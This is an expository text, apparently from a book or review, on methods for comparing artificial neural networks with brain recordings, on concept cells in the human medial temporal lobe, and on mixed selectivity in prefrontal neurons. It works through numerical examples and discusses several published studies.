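In the most common method, an experimenter shows the same images to an animal and a network, and records each neuron's average response and each unit's output. For each neuron, a regression then finds the weighted sum of the outputs of one layer's units that best matches the neuron's responses. This is a linear readout that predicts a neuron instead of a stimulus. A layer with more units than there are images could fit any responses exactly, so the regression penalizes large weights, and the test uses images left out of the fit. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, fitted the weights on 70% of the images, used another 10% to set the strength of the penalty, and predicted the responses to the remaining 20%. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over neurons.

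Noise lowers this correlation even for a perfect model. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, correct for the noise by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities. One is how well a neuron's responses agree between repeats of the same images, and the other is how well the predictions agree when the regression uses different repeats. If the raw correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.81, the corrected score is 0.5/0.72, or 0.69.

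A 2014 study by Daniel Yamins, Ha Hong and colleagues did much to popularize the method. They trained a network to categorize objects and never adjusted it to match neural data, yet its top layer predicted the responses of cells in the inferotemporal cortex well. Its middle layers predicted the responses of cells in V4, an area between V1 and the inferotemporal cortex.

A high score is easier to get than it seems, because regression can rescale whatever the layer contains. If the units vary a hundred times more with an object's shape than with its colour, regression can multiply the colour signal by a hundred and predict a neuron that responds only to colour. Apart from the effect of the penalty, a reversible linear transformation of the layer's activity does not change the score. Properties that the network represents but the neurons do not also leave the score unchanged.

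### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced in 2008, needs no fitted weights. The experimenter calculates the distance in activity space between the neurons' responses to every pair of images, and puts the distances in a table with the images along both edges. A second table holds the distances between the network layer's responses to the same pairs. The score is the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once. Because the rows and columns are images rather than neurons or voxels, the same method can compare a monkey with a person, or electrode recordings with fMRI.

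Suppose neuron 1 fires at 30 spikes per second for animals and 10 for objects, and neuron 2 fires at 30 for large things and 10 for small ones. Their combined response is then (30, 30) to a horse, (30, 10) to a mouse, (10, 30) to a truck and (10, 10) to a cup. The responses to two images that differ in one property are 20 apart, and the responses to two that differ in both, such as the horse and the cup, are about 28 apart.

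Suppose a layer has two units. One outputs 3 for animals and 0 for objects, and the other outputs 1 for large things and 0 for small ones. In this layer, the horse is 1 away from the mouse, 3 from the truck and 3.2 from the cup. Across all six pairs, the distances in the two tables have a correlation of 0.56. Regression would give a score of 1, because each neuron's response is a rescaled copy of one unit's output. RSA gives a lower score because the layer, unlike the neurons, separates animals from objects much more strongly than large things from small ones.

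Because of this sensitivity to emphasis, a few strong dimensions can decide the score. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, analysed fMRI responses to about 10,000 natural scenes per person and found reliable signals along thousands of dimensions. The variance of these dimensions fell roughly as their rank to the power −1.6, so the ten strongest hold about 80% of the variance. RSA favours the strongest dimensions even more, because correlating two tables of similarities weights each shared dimension by the square of its variance. The three strongest then account for over 97% of the score. In the study's tests, a conventional version of RSA detected only a handful of dimensions and could not distinguish a low-dimensional code from a high-dimensional one.

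Networks may make this worse because, as *Representation Biases* describes, they tend to represent some features, often the simple ones, more strongly than others. A network could compute a complex feature just as the cortex does and still get a low RSA score because the feature accounts for little of the variance in its responses. High scores can also mislead. If every animal in the image set stands on grass and every object sits on a table, a network that responds only to the background will have a distance table much like that of a cortex that distinguishes animals from objects.

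### Rotating the axes

A distance table does not show what any single neuron responds to. Kriegeskorte and Wei demonstrate this by rotating a population's responses in activity space. The rotation preserves the distances between points but changes each neuron's tuning curve, which is the projection of the points onto that neuron's axis. Here are the two neurons from the example before and after a 45-degree rotation about the centre of the four points.

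| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 30 | 30 | 20 | 34 |
| Mouse | 30 | 10 | 34 | 20 |
| Truck | 10 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Cup | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6 |

Before the rotation, neuron 1 responded to animals of any size. Afterward it fires most for a mouse, least for a truck, and equally for a horse and a cup, which have nothing obvious in common. But the population responses to the horse and the mouse are still 20 apart, and those to the horse and the cup are still 28 apart. The RSA score between the original and rotated populations is 1.

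The rotation also preserves the information, provided the noise is equally strong in every direction. A linear readout that separated animals from objects before the rotation can still do so if its weights are rotated too. The geometry determines how well a readout can make any such distinction, but not whether a few selective cells carry it or many cells share it.

### Object manifolds in the mouse

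Some questions depend on the geometry of the population responses. An object looks different from every angle and distance, and the population responses to all its appearances form its object manifold. A linear readout can recognize the object only if a flat boundary separates its manifold from those of other objects.

*Object manifold geometry across the mouse cortical visual hierarchy* (Froudarakis, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mice that watched movies of three-dimensional objects and licked a left or right spout depending on the object. The objects moved, turned and changed in size and lighting. The mice learned the task within two weeks and did equally well on views they had never seen, while a linear classifier using the pixels performed at chance.

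The experimenters then recorded 489,182 neurons across the visual cortex while mice watched the movies without a task. With equal numbers of neurons from each area, a linear decoder identified the object better from three areas to the side of V1 (LM, AL and LI) than from V1, and worse from the other six areas.

To explain the difference, they measured each area's classification capacity, which is the number of objects per neuron that a linear readout can reliably classify. Capacity is greater when the manifolds have a smaller radius, meaning that responses to one object scatter less, and a lower dimension, meaning that they scatter in fewer directions. Both radius and dimension were smaller in LM and AL than in V1. Earlier work had found that capacity also grows from layer to layer in networks trained to classify objects. This similarity between cortex and networks can be seen without matching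 units to neurons.

This does not show that the mice rely on LM and AL, because decoding from all the recorded neurons in V1 also performed at least as well as the animals did. A readout from LM or AL needs fewer neurons than one from V1. The stimuli included only four objects, and the journal's editors asked for further analyses to rule out simple visual features as an explanation.

### Matching single units

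Single neurons' axes might matter because, as Froudarakis and colleagues point out, the brain may read out an area through only a small set of its cells. A neuron can use a distinction carried by a few cells if it is connected to them, but it may need many more connections if a rotation spreads that distinction over the whole population.

The simplest test matches neurons in two populations one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximize the average correlation between tuning curves. In the example, the best pairing of the original neurons with the rotated ones gives an average correlation of only 0.71. The test shows no difference between the original neurons and the layer that barely represents size, because correlation does not depend on the scale of each unit's output.

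| Compared with the two original neurons | Regression | RSA | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with a weaker size signal | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Neurons rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

One-to-one matching requires populations of equal size. Matching each unit to its best partner removes this requirement but favours large populations. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-neuron networks with nothing in common and a six-neuron network that contains copies of both. Each small network matches the large one perfectly, which wrongly suggests that the small ones resemble each other.

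Their remedy, soft matching, gives each population a total weight of 1, shared equally among its neurons, and matches weight instead of whole neurons. When two neurons are compared with three, each of the two has a weight of 1/2 and each of the three has a weight of 1/3, so each of the two must split its weight. In the example with six neurons, each small network scores 0.5 against the large one. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter rule for image networks and keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's closest match. This rule finds reliable pairs but leaves out units without a partner.

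Khosla and Williams used soft matching to test whether networks learn the same axes. They trained two networks on the same images from different random starting weights, then gradually rotated the activity of one. The matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in early and late layers alike, whereas arbitrary axes would have produced no change on average. The score also fell for pairs of networks with different designs and pairs trained on different sets of images. A likely cause is the nonlinear function in each unit, which acts on each axis separately, so rotating the activity would change what the network computes.

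*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended this to several kinds of brain data and found consistent axes across individuals, across networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. These axes also needed fewer active neurons and less wiring than alternatives. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that networks also develop units selective for faces or food, although they have no information about the biological importance of these categories. That importance therefore cannot be the whole reason for such axes.

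The geometry is still important even when axes are consistent. *Invariant inter subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* compared several possible codes in recordings from electrodes in 19 patients, and the distances between activity patterns were the most consistent across people. Gauthaman and colleagues detected only about ten shared dimensions when they lined up people's brains by anatomy, but well over a hundred after rotating each person's activity to fit another's. They used fMRI, which pools a great many neurons in each measurement, so their results are weak evidence about single cells. Axes most likely agree between brains more than expected by chance, but far from perfectly.

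### When networks pack features together

Comparison is also harder if a population represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features' directions in activity space then cannot all be at right angles, and they may overlap differently in two systems that represent the same features.

Suppose two systems each represent three features with two neurons. In system A the features point along 0, 30 and 90 degrees. In system B the second and third features swap directions. Three images each contain one feature, at strength 1. In A, the response to the first image is 0.52 from the response to the second and 1.41 from the response to the third. In B these two distances are swapped. The responses to the second and third images are 1 apart in both systems. The correlation between the two sets of distances is almost −1, although both systems represent the same features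 and the direction of the response identifies the feature in both.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out the general case. They write the population response as **y** = *A***z**, where **z** lists the strengths of the *n* features and the matrix *A* packs them into *m* neurons. The similarity between the responses to images *i* and *j* is then

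**y**ᵢ · **y**ⱼ = **z**ᵢᵀ (*A*ᵀ*A*) **z**ⱼ,

and the matrix *A*ᵀ*A* records how much each pair of features overlaps. For a large set of images with uncorrelated features, they prove that the RSA score between two systems depends only on how alike their overlap matrices are. The same holds for centred kernel alignment, a related measure that is common in comparisons between networks.

If two systems each pack the same *n* features into *m* neurons, at random and independently, their expected similarity score is about *m*/(*m* + *n*). With 1,000 features, the score is 0.09 for 100 neurons in each system and 0.33 for 500. Regression from 100 neurons in one system also predicts only about a tenth of the variance in the other. Both systems can still contain all the information about the features. If only ten features are active in any image, the number of neurons needed to recover them is of the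 order of 10 × ln(1,000/10), or about 46.

The scores can also rank pairs of systems in the wrong order. In simulations, two systems that shared only some of their features scored higher than two with identical features, because the second pair encoded its features in fewer neurons.

Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the packing with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activity as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. On simulated data this recovered most of the lost similarity. When they compared pairs of real image networks, including versions of DINO and CLIP, the features recovered from one network usually predicted the other's activity better than the first network's raw activity did. This is weaker evidence for superposition than the simulations, because the autoencoders had twice as many features as the network had units, and they were trained partly to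 reconstruct one network's activity from the other's features. Both would improve the prediction even without superposition. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, had also found that unpacking features can reveal similarity that raw activity hides.

A low score in a published comparison between a network and a brain area therefore does not show that they represent different things. Larger networks tend to score higher, perhaps because they don't have to pack features together as much. Liu and colleagues tested no neural recordings, so it is unknown how much packing affects comparisons with brains. Their calculation assumes that the two systems pack features in unrelated ways. If brains and networks share axes to some extent, as Khosla and colleagues found, packing should lower the scores by less.

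### How well networks predict visual cortex

Feather and colleagues argue that a network should be judged against how well one brain predicts another. If a method cannot predict one monkey's neurons perfectly from another monkey's, a network should not be expected to predict them perfectly either. By this standard, the best networks are close to the limit on common tests. They reach about 90% of the agreement between individuals for macaque inferotemporal cortex and for human fMRI responses to natural images, and nearly 90% for mouse visual cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that one classic set of inferotemporal recordings is almost exhausted as a test.

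Reaching 90% of the limit set by agreement between animals is less impressive than it sounds. If one monkey's neurons predict another's with a correlation of 0.7, a network that reaches 0.63 is at 90% of the limit but explains only 40% of the variance. The limit may also be too low, because it is based on predictions from only the few hundred neurons recorded in a monkey, while the network's predictions use every unit in a layer. Outside the visual system, networks predict neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex of rodents, a region involved in navigation, almost as well as other animals' neurons do, but in a part of the monkey's frontal cortex even the best networks do much worse than other animals' neurons.

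*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) tests whether activity changes in the same way in brains and networks from one kind of object to another. Lower scores mean a closer match, and shuffled data score about 1. The difference between animate and inanimate things scored 0.39, the best of the properties tested, while what an object is made of and whether one can hold it or ride it scored about 0.73. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trains networks directly on cortical responses rather than on a task. The network trained on an area that responds to faces identified faces better than one trained on a task, which suggests that task-trained networks still miss something that the cortex represents.

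The main objection to these scores is that very different networks get nearly the same one, so a high score is weak evidence about how the cortex works. Convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual system, and transformers, whose design does not, predict cortex about equally well by regression. Networks trained to name objects predict areas that researchers associate with action and social perception as well as they predict the object areas.

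*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) reports that networks with different designs, tasks and training images learn many of the same dimensions, and that these shared dimensions are the ones that match the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its similarity to the brain. On this account, the match reflects what almost any system learns from natural images and depends little on the details of a network's design.

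But the measure may be partly responsible. A score that depends mostly on a few strong dimensions will hardly change when a network loses the weaker ones, even if the cortex represents them too. A stricter measure can also distinguish between models that regression cannot tell apart. When Khosla and Williams applied soft matching to fMRI responses from four people, convolutional networks matched the object areas better than transformers did, and all the networks matched the object areas better than the areas for action and social perception.

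## Concept cells in the human brain

Signals from the inferotemporal cortex, where monkeys have face cells, travel on to the medial temporal lobe, a group of structures deep in the brain that people need to form new memories. It includes the hippocampus, the amygdala, and the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortices. Some cells in the human medial temporal lobe respond to one particular person or place in very different pictures, and a few also respond to the written name. Researchers call these concept cells, and they are the closest thing anyone has found to a grandmother cell.

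Most of what researchers know about concept cells comes from people with epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons implant electrodes for a week or more to find where the seizures start, and thin wires at the tips can pick up spikes from individual neurons while the patients look at pictures on a laptop. Doctors choose where the electrodes go based on medical need, and researchers typically record from a few dozen neurons per patient.

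### One person in many pictures

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, searched for concept cells in eight patients. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The experimenters identified the pictures that had made a cell respond, and in a second session, usually within hours, they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

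They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were "multi-units", small groups of neurons whose spikes the experimenters could not tell apart. A unit counted as responding to a picture if it typically fired at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and this count was more than five standard deviations above its baseline. By this strict standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these units responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures.

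To test whether a unit responded to a person and not just to one photograph, the experimenters compared its responses to all pictures of that person with its responses to all other pictures. They scored the unit by the chance that a random picture of the person would produce more spikes than a random other picture, the measure Britten and colleagues had used for MT cells. A score of 1 means that every picture of the person produced more spikes than every other picture, and 0.5 is the score expected if the unit responds no differently to the two groups. They then calculated the score for 99 random sets of pictures, each as large as the set showing the person, and called the unit invariant if its real score was higher than all 99.

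Of the 132 units, 51 passed the test, with a median score of 0.94. About one in a hundred would pass by chance. Thirty-eight of the 51 responded to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a food. Eight units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object.

One neuron fired about five spikes for each photograph of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and almost none for the other pictures in a set of 87, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters of her name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. The experimenters tested names in 18 of the 21 sessions and found only eight units that responded to both a person and the person's name.

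A multi-unit in a third patient responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. The buildings look somewhat alike, which could explain this response, but the unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower".

Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, describes a later experiment in which patients saw two superimposed pictures and tried to make one of them clearer by thinking about it. A computer made each picture clearer or fainter every tenth of a second according to the firing of four neurons, each of which responded to a different picture. Patients succeeded in 69% of 864 trials.

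### The case for one cell per thing

The idea of a grandmother cell predates these recordings. According to *Genealogy of the “grandmother cell”* (Gross, 2002), Jerry Lettvin introduced the term in a parable in 1967, a few years after Jerzy Konorski proposed similar cells, which he called "gnostic units". Gross defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that responds only to one highly complex, specific and meaningful stimulus.

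The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defends a looser version of the grandmother cell idea. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he requires that the neuron code for one familiar thing and not contribute directly to representing anything else. He allows many copies of each cell, and a cell may respond weakly to other things. His argument and an older one by Horace Barlow together make the strongest case that a few dedicated cells are enough to represent a familiar thing.

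Barlow proposed in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. In his view, cells become more selective at each stage of processing, and only a small number of very informative cells are active at the highest stage. He thought that a perception corresponds to a combination of active cells, each about as specific as a word, rather than to a single cell.

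Concept cells fit this prediction well. They lie beyond the last visual areas, fire very little without the right stimulus, and respond to things that share no visual features, such as a person's face and name.

Bowers adds that a cell can respond to a thing without coding for it. A cell may fire most for one person and less for others who resemble that person, but the brain may take the person to be present only if the cell's firing crosses a threshold. Weak responses to other people would then not count against the theory.

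He also limits the theory to familiar things, which answers the old objection that the brain has too few neurons. There could never be a cell for every possible face, but the human medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons and an adult can recognize perhaps 30,000 kinds of object, which leaves more than 30,000 neurons for each. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers complains that Chang and Tsao claimed to refute the theory by showing monkeys the faces of human strangers, for which nobody had predicted dedicated cells. That is a fair complaint about their experiment, but Liang She and colleagues have since recorded face cells while monkeys looked at familiar faces. They found that the cells' axes changed, with no sign that each face had its own cell.

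The last argument for dedicated cells is that they avoid the confusion between overlapping patterns that makes dense codes hard to read. Bowers and colleagues trained artificial networks to hold several words in memory together and then examined the units one at a time. Some units came to respond to a single word, such as "cot", and the units became more selective as the overlap problem got harder (Bowers, 2017, *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*).

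Sparse codes are efficient and help avoid confusion, but a code that activates a few cells in a thousand for each thing already has both advantages. The case for cells that each code for a single thing therefore depends on whether concept cells really do so.

### How many things drive one cell

A hundred pictures are a tiny sample of what a person knows. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a reply to Bowers, point out that showing a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. Experimenters can only estimate the fraction of things that would make it respond.

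Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), made that estimate. If a cell responds to a fraction *a* of all the things a person knows, the probability that it responds to *s* out of *S* pictures is

*P*(*s* | *a*) = [*S*! / (*s*! (*S* − *s*)!)] *a*ˢ (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*).

They treated every value of *a* as equally likely before the experiment and used Bayes' rule to find how likely each value is afterward. If a cell responds to exactly one of 100 pictures, this method gives a 90% chance that *a* lies between about 0.35% and 4.6%. If the patient knows 10,000 things, the cell probably responds to between about 35 and 460 of them, even though it looked like a grandmother cell in the experiment.

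A single cell provides little evidence, so they extended the calculation to all the units in a session, including those that never responded. The data came from 1,425 units in 11 patients, and their best estimate of *a* was between 0.2% and 1%. If *a* is 0.5%, a cell would respond to 50 of 10,000 known things, and 5 million of a billion neurons would fire for each familiar thing.

The number of responses alone is a problem for the strict grandmother cell hypothesis. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each cell responded to only one of 10,000 things, the pictures would include the right one for fewer than 1% of cells, and most sessions would find no responsive units. The average session found about eight. The experimenters had chosen pictures that the patients were likely to know, which raises the rate, but it would have to rise more than twentyfold to explain the result.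 Simon Thorpe, who is sympathetic to the idea of grandmother cells, acknowledges in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* that the success rate seems too high.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that every cell has the same *a*. With *a* at 0.54%, the model predicts 16 responsive units per session, twice as many as Waydo and colleagues found. The responses came from fewer cells than expected, each responding to more pictures, so some cells are probably much less selective than others. Electrodes also miss silent cells, which would lower the average if counted, so Waydo and colleagues regard their figure as an upper bound.

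They also considered that these neurons may represent only things that have recently mattered to the patient, which would fit better with the idea of a grandmother cell. If there are 200 such things, a cell that responds to 0.5% of them responds to one.

Bowers replied that even cells with one meaning each could produce Waydo's numbers. He and colleagues examined a model of reading that has a separate unit for each of about 30,000 words. The unit for DOG responds most to DOG, but it also responds above baseline to LOG, FOG and JOG, and a typical unit responds to about 50 words. So finding that a cell responds to about 50 things is not enough to show whether it has one meaning or several.

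The stimuli that drive one concept cell may share only a history, rather than physical features such as the letters common to DOG and FOG. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, show a neuron that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name and to the actor Dolph Lundgren. Both actors played Rocky's opponents in the *Rocky* films. The neuron did not respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

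Almost any set of things fits some single description, so the theory would no longer rule anything out if a defender could say that this neuron codes for one thing, Rocky's opponents. Plaut and McClelland consider this the central difficulty, and ask, for instance, whether a particular tulip on McClelland's dining table would need its own cell. Bowers answered that it would need one only if McClelland could tell it from other tulips. That settles the tulip question, but not how to treat a neuron that responds to two actors whom the patient can easily tell apart.

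### Recognition and memory

People can apparently recognize familiar people without concept cells. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite the patient H.M., who had much of the medial temporal lobe, where these cells are found, surgically removed on both sides. He could no longer form new memories, but he scored close to normal on tests of perception and general knowledge.

The timing also suggests a role in memory. Concept cells begin to respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, some 200 milliseconds after monkey face cells have changed their code. They also fire when a patient recalls the person without seeing a picture. When patients learned to link two unrelated things, some cells that had responded to one soon began responding to the other. In about half of these cases the new response was as fast as the old one, so the cell had probably changed its tuning rather than responding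 only after the patient remembered the first thing.

Another research group has argued that some of these cells respond to visual features that several faces share, much as monkey face cells do. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that this group showed each picture only once and counted any response two standard deviations above baseline, which random variation alone would often produce. Quian Quiroga led the 2005 work and so has a stake in the answer, but a threshold that low does make false positives likely. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, also report that cells in the medial temporal lobe tend not to represent sensory detail. They suggest that a full memory combines these cells with cells in the neocortex that do represent it.

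### Categories across the population

All these studies analysed only the units that responded strongly. That can exaggerate how selective the population is, because a unit that fires slightly more for all animals would be left out. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) instead analysed all 4,917 units they recorded from 25 patients. All the patients saw the same 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories such as birds, fruit, furniture and musical instruments.

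By the usual criterion, 785 units responded to at least one picture. Many looked like concept cells, and 57% of the responsive units in the hippocampus responded to just one of the 100 pictures. The team then used representational similarity analysis to compare the population responses to every pair of pictures. In all four regions, pictures from the same category produced more similar activity than pictures from different categories.

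An automatic method that grouped similar responses, without being given the categories, almost perfectly recovered the ten categories from the amygdala and the hippocampus. It also found larger groups, which in the amygdala combined fruit with man-made food, and birds and insects with wild animals. None of this structure appeared when the team compared the images' pixels.

A decoder trained on half the pictures in each category could identify the categories of the rest. A decoder trained to identify individual pictures tended to confuse pictures from the same category, such as one bird with another.

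The same category structure appeared in the units that had responded to no picture. Many units with very weak preferences can together produce this. Suppose a unit's average response to animals differs from its average response to tools by a tenth of a standard deviation. A decoder using this unit alone would tell animals from tools correctly 52% of the time. With 400 such units and independent noise, a decoder that added up their evidence would be correct 84% of the time.

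Reber and colleagues pooled units from different patients, so the units' noise was largely independent, unlike noise within one brain. The task may also have helped to create one of the larger groupings. In the hippocampus, responses to man-made and natural things were clearly separate, but the patients were pressing a button to say which kind each thing was. They typically pressed it after about 670 milliseconds, within the one-second window in which the team counted spikes. The task cannot explain the ten smaller categories.

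### Decoding a film

Isolated pictures of famous people are an unusual stimulus. In *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, Gerken, Darcher and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,286 neurons while 29 patients watched all of the 83-minute romantic comedy *500 Days of Summer*. They labelled every frame by which main characters were visible, whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and whether the camera angle or the scene had just changed.

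Few neurons responded consistently when a character appeared, and only 46 did so for Summer, one of the film's two leads. Changes in camera angle had a much stronger effect, with over half the cells in the parahippocampal cortex responding to them.

The decoder was a recurrent neural network that received the spikes of all the neurons from 0.8 seconds before to 0.8 seconds after each frame. Its score was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

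| What the decoder had to detect | Score |
|---|---|
| Any person in view | 0.36 |
| Indoors or outdoors | 0.31 |
| One of the three main characters | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Change of scene or camera angle | 0.18 to 0.20 |

The character Summer is visible in about half the frames, so her score of 0.31 means the decoder was right about 65% of the time. The decoder did worst on camera and scene changes, although more cells responded to camera changes than to any other feature. For characters and settings, a linear readout did as well as the neural network.

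When the team retrained the decoder without any of the neurons that had responded to Summer's appearance, it detected her about as well as before. Removing the neurons that responded to camera changes made the decoder clearly worse at detecting those changes. The most useful neurons for detecting Summer came from many patients and all regions, and few of them had responded when she appeared. A decoder that used only the best 500 neurons scored 0.38, slightly better than one that used all 2,286.

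These scores are low partly because the team tested the decoder strictly. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a decoder can do well by recognizing frames very close to those it trained on. When the team split the frames into training and test sets at random, the decoder scored 0.99 for Summer. With at least 32 seconds between training and test frames, the score fell to 0.31. Gerken and colleagues suspect that an earlier study with much higher scores left no such gaps.

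The film study is good evidence that a population can carry information about a character even when few cells respond selectively to her. It is weaker evidence about concept cells, which respond mostly to familiar people, because the team chose a film whose actors were little known in Germany, and most of the patients had never seen them. The decoder may also have used signals other than Summer's identity. She tends to appear in certain places and conversations, and the team labelled only what was visible, not the sound. The 32-second gaps do not remove associations that last for the whole film.

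### Events and their contexts

To recall one of many dinners with a friend, a person's brain must connect the friend with a time, a place or a purpose. In one theory, the hippocampus gives each event its own small set of cells, so that similar events do not interfere with each other. In another, cells for the elements of an event, including concept cells, fire together, and events with the same elements share cells.

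Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, looked for the first kind of code in published recordings from 55 patients. The patients had studied a list of pictures and later saw them again mixed with new ones. If each studied picture has its own small set of cells, a few cells should fire very strongly for a few old pictures and for no new ones. The average response would hardly change, but the distribution of spike counts would have a longer upper tail for old pictures. Skewness is the usual measure of this asymmetry.

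In 736 hippocampal neurons, skewness was 4.17 for old pictures and 3.05 for new ones, and the difference vanished when the researchers left out the highest 0.25% of the counts. This is the predicted pattern, but the statistical support is weak. The difference within the hippocampus was not significant (*p* = 0.07), and the difference between the hippocampus and the amygdala, which showed no such tail of high counts, was barely significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.049).

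The result was stronger for pictures when a cell's firing had risen from low to high during their first showing. Skewness in the hippocampus was 6.79 for these pictures, and the difference from new pictures remained significant after correction for the four groups tested (*p* = 0.004). Earlier research in another laboratory had found the same overall pattern with words, which makes the result more credible. But skewness depends on a very small number of extreme counts.

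Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, tested the second theory more directly. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?", followed by two pictures, one after the other. The patient then chose the picture that better fitted the question. Each session used five questions and four pictures, so the same picture appeared in five contexts.

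The team tested whether each neuron's firing during the pictures depended on the picture, the question, or a particular combination of the two. One neuron responded to a biscuit whatever the question was. Another fired during all four pictures when the question had been "Older?". A third responded to a picture of a train only when the patient had to judge which picture was brighter.

| Firing depended on | Neurons out of 3,109 |
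|---|---|
| The picture | 597 |
| The question | 200 |
| Both the picture and the question | 73, included in both rows above |
| A specific combination of picture and question | 50 |

Chance would produce about three neurons in each of the first, second and last rows. The 597 can't be used to estimate how common picture cells are, because the team chose each session's four pictures from those that had driven a cell in an earlier test. They did not select the questions this way.

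Each combination appears in only a fifth as many trials as each picture, which makes its effect harder to detect, so the test may have missed some combination cells. But the average effect of combinations over all 3,109 neurons, significant or not, was barely larger than in shuffled data. In rats and mice, by contrast, the firing of hippocampal cells depends heavily on context.

Representing 1,000 things in 100 contexts takes 1,100 kinds of cell if content and context have separate cells, and 100,000 if every combination has its own. Separate cells also make it easy to apply what one has learned in one context to another. Bausch and colleagues trained a decoder to identify the question from the context cells during some pictures, and it also worked during others.

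The brain still has to link a picture to its context. Bausch and colleagues found that, after repeated trials pairing pictures with questions, the firing of picture cells in the entorhinal cortex predicted the firing of context cells in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. This would allow a picture to bring back its context, as the second theory requires, though a correlation in timing does not show that one group drives the other.

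The overlap between the two groups of cells is small but larger than expected by chance. Bausch and colleagues found 73 neurons sensitive to both the picture and the question, compared with about 38 expected if the two sensitivities were unrelated. In the hippocampus, 21% of the picture cells were also sensitive to the question, compared with 7% of the other cells.

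## Neurons that respond to combinations

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on more than one task variable. Bausch and colleagues found few such neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, but they are common in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that matters for planning and following rules. One cell there may respond to a picture, the current rule and the animal's next movement, while its neighbour responds to a different mixture, which makes such cells hard to label. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the theorist Stefano Fusi complains that neuroscience spent decades "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". He argues that mixing is useful because it lets a simple readout respond to combinations of variables.

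### Adding and multiplying

Suppose an experiment has two variables, a light *L* and a tone *T*, each either off (0) or on (1). The firing rate *r* of a neuron with pure selectivity depends on only one of them, as in *r* = 10 + 20*L*. In a neuron with linear mixed selectivity, the two effects add, as in *r* = 10 + 10*L* + 10*T*. In a neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on the other. For example, a neuron with *r* = 10 + 20*LT* fires above its resting rate only when the light and tone are both on.

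| Condition | Light cell | Tone cell | Sum cell | Product cell | Exactly one on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Light only | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Tone only | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Both on | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | No |

An animal might have to press a lever when exactly one of the two signals is on, a rule known as exclusive-or. No linear readout of the light, tone and sum cells can implement this rule. Every weighted sum of their responses has the form *S* = *c* + *pL* + *qT*. This sum equals *c* with both signals off and *c* + *p* + *q* with both on, for a total of 2*c* + *p* + *q*. The values for the light alone and the tone alone, *c* + *p* and *c* + *q*, have the same total. To follow the rule, *S* would have to be above the threshold for each single signal and below it in the other two conditions, which would make the single-signal total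 larger.

The sum cell doesn't help because its rate is always the average of the light and tone cells' rates. With the product cell, adding the light and tone cells' rates and subtracting twice the product cell's rate gives 0, 20, 20 and 0 in the four conditions, so a threshold of 10 is enough to apply the rule.

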